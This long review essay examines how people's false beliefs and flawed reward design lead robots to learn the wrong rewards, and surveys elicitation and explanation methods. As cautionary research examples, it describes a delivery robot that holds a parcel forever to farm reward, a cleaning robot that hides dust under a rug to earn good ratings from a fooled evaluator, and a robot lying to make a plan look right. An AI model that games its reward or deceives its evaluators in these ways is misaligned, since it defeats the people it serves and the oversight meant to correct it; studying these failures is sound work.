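Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid of 6 by 12 tiles without falling into a hole. Everyone had the same goal, but one group read that the ground was stable and that Elfie could safely walk along the edge of a hole, while the other read that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes, so she might fall in. Both groups read that tiles away from the edges were safe.

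After reading this, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along an edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback, each on five maps:

- choosing the better of two routes
- correcting a planned route by dragging points on it
- stopping Elfie with up to five obstacles, after which she planned a new route from there

The researchers computed the best routes for stable and for slippery ground and scored the feedback by how close it came to each. Participants who read that the ground was stable gave feedback closer to the routes for stable ground. The published effects add up to a difference of about one standard deviation, whether participants saw the maps drawn as grass or as ice.

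A mediation analysis estimates how much of this difference passed through the participants' beliefs, as measured by the slip rating. The part that did was 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92), a little over half of the difference, and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55), about a third. The analysis found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from choices to corrections would probably not stop false beliefs from affecting the feedback.

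Random assignment makes it very likely that the text changed the feedback. The evidence that it worked by changing beliefs is weaker, because nobody can assign beliefs at random. A naturally cautious person may both expect Elfie to slip and prefer long routes, although the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier ratings and routes. Compliance could also explain the part of the effect that did not operate through the rating. The warning began with "BE CAREFUL!", and some participants may have chosen long routes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

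Participants never saw Elfie walk, so neither text was false. The trial therefore shows how a false belief would affect feedback, but not how often people have one. Shaheen and colleagues say that watching the agent could bring people's beliefs closer to the truth, but they leave testing this to future work. They point out that people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, and that a cautious user might always stop the agent before it could show that an edge was safe.

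A false belief of this kind can easily lead the robot to infer a false reward. The researchers' model gives −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole, with a one-in-three chance of slipping next to a hole. For a participant who believes this, stepping on an edge tile carries an expected penalty of about 33. If the ground is in fact stable and the robot assumes that the participant knows this, it can explain the feedback only as a dislike of the edge tiles themselves. Ignoring discounting, a robot that learned a penalty of 33 for each edge tile would walk up to 33 extra steps to avoid a safe one.

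This mistake comes from the inference, not from a lack of suitable rewards. Elfie has one goal and some forbidden states, so by the earlier penalty argument, a single reward works on both kinds of ground if each has a safe route to the cookie.

### A car that might crash

The trial changed what people believed about the domain. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) instead studies people's beliefs about how well the agent will behave, which belong to the planning function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour, usually choices between two examples.

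Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one, after which it wins 1 or loses 1. A person who thinks the agent will win 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent will win only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.4, and the preference teaches the agent to choose the worse action. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge actions by what they expect the agent to do next. Common models of preferences instead assume that people consider only the rewards in the behavior they are shown, or that they expect the agent to act perfectly afterwards.

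To test whether such expectations matter, researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same road, but the car drove faster in one, for example by overtaking a slow driver, and more cautiously in the other.

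People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash prefers caution more strongly is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other does. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

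The result depends on heavy filtering. Attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the researchers dropped another 8 at random to get three groups of 46. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The introductory video may have affected people's confidence, in which case this filter could have made the groups less comparable. Seeing a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, although participants who had seen it wrote more critical comments about the car's own skills, according to GPT-4's ratings. The study doesn't show how much harm the changed preferences would do, because nobody trained a car on the answers.

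### When it helps to expect mistakes

Dandekar and colleagues examined the harm in a simulation. An agent had to cross a 7×7 grid to a goal worth 200, with two cliff cells worth −200 on the straight line between start and goal. It made a random move with a fixed probability. Simulated labellers compared routes using an assumed value for this probability, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

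| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Labellers with the correct belief did best in three of the four columns. But when the agent made 10% random moves, labellers who expected no mistakes did about twice as well as those who expected the right number. When the agent made 50% random moves, labellers who expected 10% did worse than those who expected none, even though their belief was closer to the truth. So the table supports the claim that assuming a perfect agent can do harm, but not a rule that labellers should always hold the most accurate belief.

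The researchers also prove a bound on the harm. If labellers misjudge the value of one action in one state by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained agent, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), or ten times δ with a discount factor of 0.9. A version for several errors weights each one by how often the agent visits the state, so a mistake about a rarely visited state does little harm.

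The bound assumes preferences without noise and an agent that can learn a separate action for each state. The proof also treats the values under the ideal belief as the trained agent's actual values. The definitions don't guarantee that the two match, because any belief that leads to the best training result counts as ideal.

### Experts who write the wrong reward

People who write rewards usually work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers said they had designed the rewards in their papers on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the car behaved well. In a survey of 24 experts reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

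Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function.

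A very simple reward is correct for this task, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Yet 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policies differed significantly from what they intended. The researchers concluded from the experts' comments that many had used the reward to grade how good each situation was, whereas the agent maximises total reward over time.

Sensible grades can add up to a bad reward. Suppose the food is six steps from the water, and an expert gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both. On a typical good trip, the agent walks six steps to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, walks six steps back and drinks. Even if the drinking step earns 0.8, the trip earns 6 × 0.8 + 10 + 0.8 = 15.6 in 23 steps, or 0.68 per step. An agent that never eats, but stays at the water and drinks whenever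 it is thirsty, earns more, at least 0.72 per step.

These experts could go wrong even if they understood the grid. An expert who understood it and foresaw all the optimal policies would have rejected such a reward, so the error lies in the planning function. The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* assumes that the human has foreseen those policies, so this error can mislead it. Given the reward above and a human who is right about the grid, the algorithm would list the food as possibly forbidden. The agent can avoid the food and still earn the highest total reward, so the algorithm would leave the agent at the water without asking any questions.

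The 53% doesn't mean that over half of the trained agents failed, because an agent that stops learning early may never find the bad optimal policy. A reward can also work with one learning method and fail with another. In computer experiments on the same task, Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by how well the trained agents did. The rankings had little correlation across different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Among the experts, 68% had written a reward that was overfitted, meaning that it suited their own choice of algorithm or settings but did worse than some alternative more generally. (No whole number out of 30 gives 68%, so this figure must come from a smaller group.)

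Later work looks for ways to check a reward before relying on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from adjusting rewards by hand to learning them. Such a check is unreliable when the preferences are based on a mistake. If the person prefers long routes because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, a reward that sends the robot on needless detours may still pass the check.

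### Paying for the parcel instead of the delivery

The reward function gives the agent 0.8 for not being thirsty, so it rewards a means as well as the end. Designers often do this on purpose, because an agent learns faster if it also receives rewards on the way to a distant goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go in an example with three states, which the following story illustrates.

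A robot waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives with probability ε = 0.01 at each step. Once it has a parcel, the robot can hold it for a reward of −1 per step, or deliver it for a reward of 20 and return to the depot. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward for holding a parcel from −1 to 1. The table gives the average reward per step.

| | Under the true reward | Under the designer's reward |
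|---|---|---|
| Deliver each parcel at once | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Hold the first parcel forever | −1 | 1 |

A round of waiting, holding and delivering takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 under the true reward and 21 under the designer's reward. The robot can earn the designer's reward at every step by holding one parcel, so it never delivers anything. This is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

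The robot gets stuck if the reward for holding the parcel is more than ε/(1 + ε) times the reward for delivery. Here that threshold is only about 0.2. If parcels arrived more often, with ε = 1/15, the threshold would be a sixteenth of the delivery reward, or 1.25, and the robot would not get stuck with the designer's reward of 1.

Two conditions make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- **The end is rare.** Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Here the robot has to wait a long time between deliveries.
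- **The means is easy to repeat.** Some states have a low reward of their own but promise a high one later, and the agent can visit them often. Here the robot can hold the parcel for as long as it likes.

Marklund and colleagues use average reward, which gives the distant future full weight. Discounting can hide the trap. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the parcel forever is worth 10 under the designer's reward and delivering it at once is worth about 20, so the robot delivers. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding it is worth 100 and delivering it about 41, so the robot keeps the parcel. A designer who tested the reward only at 0.9 would see nothing wrong, which is the kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

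Rewarding a means to an end is sometimes harmless. In this example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for picking up a parcel instead of for holding one. The robot would then have to deliver its parcel before it could earn that reward again.

Rewards learned from people's choices can have the same fault even if nobody intends to reward progress. Suppose people choose between single steps by considering both the immediate reward and what they expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard learning method, which assumes that people consider only the immediate reward, then learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as the reward. (They assume unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states.)

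In the parcel example, being at the depot has the lowest long-term value. Compared with that, holding a parcel is worth 18.6 more and having just delivered one is worth 19.8 more. Someone who looks ahead sees a robot with a parcel as having almost finished its job. But a robot that treats these values as rewards earns 18.6 more for each step it holds the parcel than for a step at the depot, so it has no reason to let go.

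This result is theoretical, but there is some evidence that people give feedback this way. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, who found that people often reward an action for being a good choice rather than for its immediate result. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to pass a ladder to reach a key, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would bring it no further reward. They caution that their formal definition, in which the faulty reward is an exact blend of true reward and long-term value, is probably too strict for real cases like these.

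### Learning the belief along with the reward

If a person's feedback depends on both their wishes and their beliefs, a robot can try to infer both. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) does this with people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. The method starts with probabilities for different reward functions and beliefs about the domain, then updates both together to fit the ratings. An exact calculation would be too complex, so the method approximates it with variational inference.

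Elfie's task shows how this could work. Someone who keeps her away from edges may believe that the ground is slippery or may simply dislike edge tiles. As long as the penalty for a fall is 100, a one-in-three chance of slipping and a fixed penalty of 33 for edge tiles lead to nearly the same feedback, and more maps of the same kind won't help much to tell the two apart. If every hole had a net that reduced the penalty for a fall to 3, the expected penalty for an edge tile would drop to 1 for a person who fears slipping but stay at 33 for one who dislikes edges. If the way round took two extra steps, the first person should usually send Elfie past the edge and the second should send her round.

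Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both explanations and uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1. If the person sends Elfie past the edge, the robot can nearly rule out the dislike. If they send her round, the probability of the dislike rises only to 79%, because someone who fears slipping would also choose that route 27% of the time. Varied situations can therefore help the robot distinguish a belief from a wish if it is roughly right about how people turn the two into choices. Otherwise, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

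Gong and Zhang tested their method in a simulated domain and with users whose beliefs about a robot were biased by its appearance. They report that the method recovered people's true preferences, where earlier methods could have misread them completely. Their test supports the idea that a robot can separate what people want from what they believe, at least for this kind of bias. In the simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. When the robot ignored these false beliefs, the error in the reward it inferred grew with the error in the beliefs.

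### Dust under the rug

People can also be wrong about what an agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers evaluators who judge behaviour too complex for them to follow. It proposes that the learner interpret each judgement using a belief model, which describes what the evaluator thinks happened.

Suppose a person rates a cleaning robot 1 when it removes the dust and −1 when it leaves dust on the floor. When it sweeps the dust under the rug, the person sees a clean floor, believes the dust is gone and rates it 1. A robot that assumes the ratings reflect what actually happened learns that hiding dust is as good as removing it. A robot with a correct model of the person's beliefs can treat the third rating as more evidence that removing dust is good. It then infers from the rating for visible dust that dust left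 in the room is worth −1, wherever it is.

Some ambiguity can remain even with a correct belief model, and Lang and Forré analyse when it does. In the cleaning example, if the person had never seen any dust left behind, they would have rated only rooms they believed to be clean. The robot then couldn't learn from those ratings how much they minded dust, whatever belief model it used. The robot also has to assume that they mind hidden dust as much as visible dust. If they might not care about dust they can't see, the robot can't use their rating for visible dust to work out how much they mind hidden dust.

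A precise model of someone's beliefs is hard to get, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called "belief model covering". Roughly, the robot may use a broader model, as long as it can express everything the true one can. For the cleaning robot, a broader model might allow for people who look under the rug as well as those who don't. This makes ratings harder to interpret, because a high rating for hidden dust could then come from a person who looked and didn't mind. Lang and Forré also tentatively propose using the internal representations of adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to mimic what evaluators believe. Experiments would need to test whether these representations match people's actual mistakes.

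### Tasks where no reward would have worked

None of these experiments gives people a task for which every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. For Elfie and the hungry agent, suitable rewards exist. In the driving study, participants weren't asked for a reward and no car was trained, so it can't show whether a suitable reward exists. The parcel example starts from a true reward that would make the robot deliver the parcel. The studies show that people misunderstand agents in ways the theory assumes, but not that such misunderstandings ever leave a person without any reward that works.

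Researchers could test this directly using the hub between two checkpoints. They could give participants the wrong map, ask them to write a reward on single steps that makes the robot visit both checkpoints, and compute what the robot would do on that map and on the correct one. By the earlier proof, no such reward could work on both maps. It is an open question whether people who saw the robot fail would keep changing the numbers, suspect the map, or ask for a way to reward the robot for having visited both checkpoints.

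A robot that learned the participant's reward and beliefs perfectly would still fail this task if it maximised that reward on the correct map, for the same reason that inverse reward design fails there.

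## Proposals to repair reward design: explanations, questions and structured elicitation

A simple, correct reward existed for the hungry agent, but about half of the experts wrote a different one that had results they didn't intend. When a working reward exists and people would accept it, the obvious remedy is to help them write it.

Reward functions are worth keeping for other reasons too. Unlike an expectation set, a reward function ranks outcomes, so the user who gave 1 for good tea and 0.2 for poor tea has told the robot what to do when the good leaves are out of reach. Even a robot that works under constraints instead of a reward uses single-reward planners for much of its computation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adds that a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of measured quantities, is easy to interpret and works with successor features. These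 store how much of each quantity a policy will collect, so the robot can quickly re-evaluate the policy when someone changes the weights.

### Correcting the human's beliefs

Model reconciliation changes the human's beliefs about the domain and keeps the reward the same. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. The human doesn't know this and expects the robot to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, so the extra step of tucking in the arm looks pointless to them. Telling the human only that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in is enough to make the plan optimal in their model.

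An explanation here is a set of true facts about the robot's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the human's model once the human accepts them. The algorithm starts from the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on until the plan becomes optimal, so it finds a smallest complete explanation.

Facts that the human learns later can undo such an explanation. If they find out that the robot must also lower its torso to move, but not that tucking in the arm lowers the torso, they will think the plan lacks a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also compute the smallest explanation that no further true fact can undo. For Fetch, it consists of the facts that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

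*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends the definition of an explanation to Markov decision processes. An explanation can correct transition probabilities, rewards or the discount factor, and the robot looks for a minimal set of corrections that makes its policy optimal from the human's point of view.

### One true statement about the switches

In the two-switch example, rewards can depend only on which switch the robot presses. Any reward that works must favour switch 2, so the human rejects it. If the robot tells the human that switch 2 leads to the safe state, the same reward becomes human-sufficient. The explanation changes the answer to the third of the four questions, whether a reward that works can also look right to the human.

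It matters which true statement the robot makes. If it says only that switch 1 leads to the unsafe state, the human will think that both switches do, and will reject every reward. Even the helpful statement doesn't ensure that they write the working reward. Taken literally, it leaves them thinking that both switches are safe, so a reward that favours switch 1 looks just as good. Only both statements together make every reward that looks right to the human work. (Someone who knows that there is one safe switch and one unsafe one needs only one of them.)

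The standard definition of a complete explanation would produce neither statement. When the reward favours switch 2, pressing switch 2 is already optimal in the human domain, even though the human expects it to end badly, so the definition requires no explanation. In the hall with the plain door reward, going straight on is optimal in both domains, so the smallest complete explanation is also empty, and the human never hears about the puddle.

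To repair reward design, the robot would have to look for facts that help the human judge whether a reward meets their expectations, not just whether a plan is optimal. To find such facts, it would need some idea of those expectations, which the query algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* could supply.

Rewarding the safe state itself raises a different difficulty, because each of the two statements is then a smallest complete explanation. The human values both switches at 9 after hearing the first statement and at 0 after hearing the second. Pressing switch 2 is optimal either way, but only the first statement tells the human that the robot will succeed. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that smallest explanations are not unique and that people value theoretically equivalent ones differently.

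A full correction makes the human domain the same as the robot domain. If the human also anticipates the optimal policies, they will accept any reward that works. But this doesn't help with the patrol that must spend exactly half its time in each room, because the human in that example had no false beliefs to correct.

### What explanations cost

To test their algorithms, Chakraborti and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the robot's model to create the human's. In a planetary rover domain, one or two of the ten differences between the models were enough for a complete explanation, but a logistics domain required four or all five. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

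In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a later paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people using maps of a disaster site. In one study, 22 participants had to convince a teammate with an outdated map that a route was the best one. Participants who could explain as they liked usually pointed out every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave a complete explanation that was as short as possible.

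In another study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was optimal, and most who asked for an explanation judged correctly. When the route was already optimal on their own map, participants still asked for one about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged asking, since a correct judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and requesting an explanation lost 5. If an explanation made the answer certain, asking raised the expected score of anyone less than about 93% sure.

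*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes map studies of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is natural and effective. The studies suggest that people can use such corrections to judge a plan. But no participant wrote a reward function, so the studies don't show that corrections help people write better ones.

The original method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that the human plans as well as the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic, because describing everything one believes is cumbersome, and uses a language model to predict how the human's model differs from the robot's. Sreedharan and colleagues have observers read facts about the robot and then label its steps as understandable or not. A model trained on these labels predicts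 which facts would help a new user, if that user believes the same things as the observers.

Their warehouse example shows why guessing is risky. A new employee wonders why the robot keeps visiting its docking station. Telling the employee that the station recharges the robot won't help if they think its battery is full.

All these methods let the robot tell the human only facts from its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the robot could make a plan look right by lying. A partial truth can also mislead, as when the human came to think that both switches were safe.

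### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot explain what it is unsure about. Their robot learns a reward from demonstrations in which a person guides its arm as it carries coffee across a table. Suppose the person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot can't tell which, because it assumes that people choose paths as follows:

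P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i, such as distance from the laptop, along the path τ. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the path, so a product near zero could mean either that the person didn't care about the feature or that they didn't attend to it.

To find features the person may have neglected, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variance for simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. Suppose the average variance is 1 for simulated demonstrators who attend to the laptop and 5 for those who ignore it. With ten demonstrations and a chi-squared distribution, an observed variance of 4 is about 1,300 times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended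 to it. A variance of 2 is about equally likely either way.

A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When fitting the reward, the robot relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and mainly on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions: without being given any guidance, after watching the robot's current path, and after an explanation. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale after the explanation, but worsened by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

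Most of this gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the reward also got worse by 0.017 after an explanation. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise the robot doesn't know what the person was attending to. That is a fair defence, but it means the explanation helped mainly by letting the robot interpret the demonstrations correctly, and much less by improving them.

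The wording was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people kept as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and came closer. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload. Only five of the 12 preferred them, while five preferred to watch the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. The participants knew all the aims of the task beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show whether the method uncovers wishes that people have forgotten to express.

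The method addresses the fourth question, whether the human would write the working reward, by recovering weights that the human failed to convey. It fails when the human holds a consistent false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery will guide Elfie away from every edge, so the variance is low and the robot learns the false penalty without asking about it.

A person who thinks both routes are dry, unaware of the puddle in the hall, might take each half the time. The robot would then ask how to handle puddles, which would alert the person to the one ahead. If the person always went straight on, the robot would have no reason to ask.

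The robot also asks nothing if a person demonstrates patrols that always split the time equally. It learns some weight for time in room A, but no such weight can guarantee an equal split.

Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat attention as all or nothing and as constant throughout a session. They also suggest that the robot should first ask whether a feature matters. At present, someone who doesn't care about the laptop may have to demonstrate how to handle it, and the robot could mistake the result for a preference.

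### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox start with a description of the task instead of demonstrations. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters until the answer is a fundamental objective. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". Each fundamental objective then gets one or more measurable outcome variables, such as the duration of a trip.

Measuring all the variables may be expensive and redundant, so the designer draws a graph of which variables cause which and assigns each a cost. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose trip time costs 1 to measure and passenger discomfort costs 10 because it requires a survey. If the only causes of discomfort in the graph are jerky driving (cost 2) and cabin temperature (cost 1), the cheapest cover is trip time, jerky driving and cabin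 temperature, which cost 4 in total.

A set of variables is a cover exactly when it blocks every path from the graph's root causes to the variables the designer needs. Shi and Knox therefore treat the graph as a network of pipes in which each variable's capacity equals its cost. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the total cost of a lowest-cost cover, and standard algorithms find both the flow and the cover in polynomial time.

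A cover that takes little effort to produce can still make a bad reward. If cabin temperature is a term in a linear reward, the robot will make the cabin either as hot or as cold as it can, but the passengers want neither. The designer would have to replace that term with the distance from a comfortable temperature.

Replacing an outcome with its cause can also bring back the undelivered parcel problem. If the graph shows holding a parcel as the only cause of delivery, and holding is easier to measure, the cover replaces delivery with holding. Preventing this would require the graph to also include the robot's decision to hand the parcel over.

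The last step sets the weights by asking about hypothetical outcomes, such as whether someone would rather arrive ten minutes earlier or pay five dollars less. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights. With two positive weights, only their ratio matters, so an angle between 0° and 90° can represent them. If each answer halves the range, seven answers narrow it to about 0.7°. In general, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ increases with the precision required.

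Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so some remain whatever the answer is. But this also means the method can't detect mistakes. One wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights, and someone who errs 5% of the time has about a 30% chance of getting at least one of seven questions wrong.

The designer has to know what causes what, how much each variable costs and which variables the robot can observe during training, but not how the robot plans. The preference questions still work when the human has false beliefs about the domain, because they are only about outcomes. A human who mixes up the two switches can still say they prefer the safe state, and a reward for that state works in both domains.

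The causal graph is more vulnerable. Suppose the human draws pressing switch 1 as the only cause of reaching the safe state, and presses are easier to observe than end states. The cover that is easiest to observe then rewards pressing switch 1, which takes the robot to the unsafe state. So the framework helps with the fourth question if the graph is right, but if the graph is wrong, the human may do worse than by rewarding the outcome.

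In the patrol example, an outcome variable could measure the difference between the times the robot spends in the two rooms over a whole run. Penalising this difference captures the goal of an equal split in every run, although the robot needs memory to act on it. No score of this kind can capture the goal of a split that is equal only on average.

Shi and Knox present the framework as a step towards an interactive tool for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. They report no experiments or user study, so it is unknown how much effort such a user would need to list objectives and draw the graph.

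### Carrying a reward over to new objects

A reward that works in training can fail when the robot meets something unfamiliar. In the main example of Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Later the robot finds modelling clay and a toothbrush, which its reward function has never covered. GIFT proceeds in three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary paths for the same scene and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies". The person doesn't have to state it.
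2. Given this intent, the model matches each new object to an object from training or labels it a distractor.
3. The robot applies the old reward as if each new object were its match.

Here the clay is treated like a paintbrush, and the toothbrush is a distractor. If the intent were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would also be a distractor.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT in simulation on four tasks with over 50 new objects. It was better at predicting which of two paths the simulated human preferred than methods that matched objects by appearance, by similar descriptions, or with a language model but no intent. They report that it improved on the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the other two. GIFT also favoured the right objects in tests with a real robot arm.

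They also prove that the matching changes the reward only slightly if the matched objects are similar under the intent. But the bound compares the result with what the learned reward would give the new object directly, not with what the human wants. It also assumes that the learned reward already gives similar values to objects that are similar under the intent, in which case the robot would hardly need the matching.

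GIFT helps with the fourth question because the human doesn't have to foresee every object. However, a new object can only take on the role of an old one. If the language model matches lava to grass, lava gets the mild penalty for grass, and if it labels lava a distractor, the robot treats it as irrelevant. False beliefs can spread in the same way. If a person guides Elfie away from safe edges, the model might infer a general wish to avoid edges and apply it everywhere.

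In principle, the matching could also avoid the limit in Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment*, which concerns a single reward function that has to suit both domains. Suppose the human rewards pressing switch 1. If the language model inferred that the human wants the safe state, and had information about where the switches lead, it could match the real switch 2 to the switch 1 in the reward. The robot would then press the right switch. Exchanging the two checkpoints would solve the hub problem in the same way. Amin and colleagues didn't test such cases, and their method matches objects by their role in the human's intent, without checking what the robot's actions do.

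Matching wouldn't help with the equal split. In a new building, the robot would treat two unfamiliar rooms as A and B, and the old reward would fail for the same reason as before.

GIFT requires no further work from the user when the robot meets new objects, but it gives no warning if the inferred intent is wrong. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may make the intent too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT doesn't yet estimate its confidence or abstain when its confidence is low. They suggest that a later version could refine the intent by asking the user.
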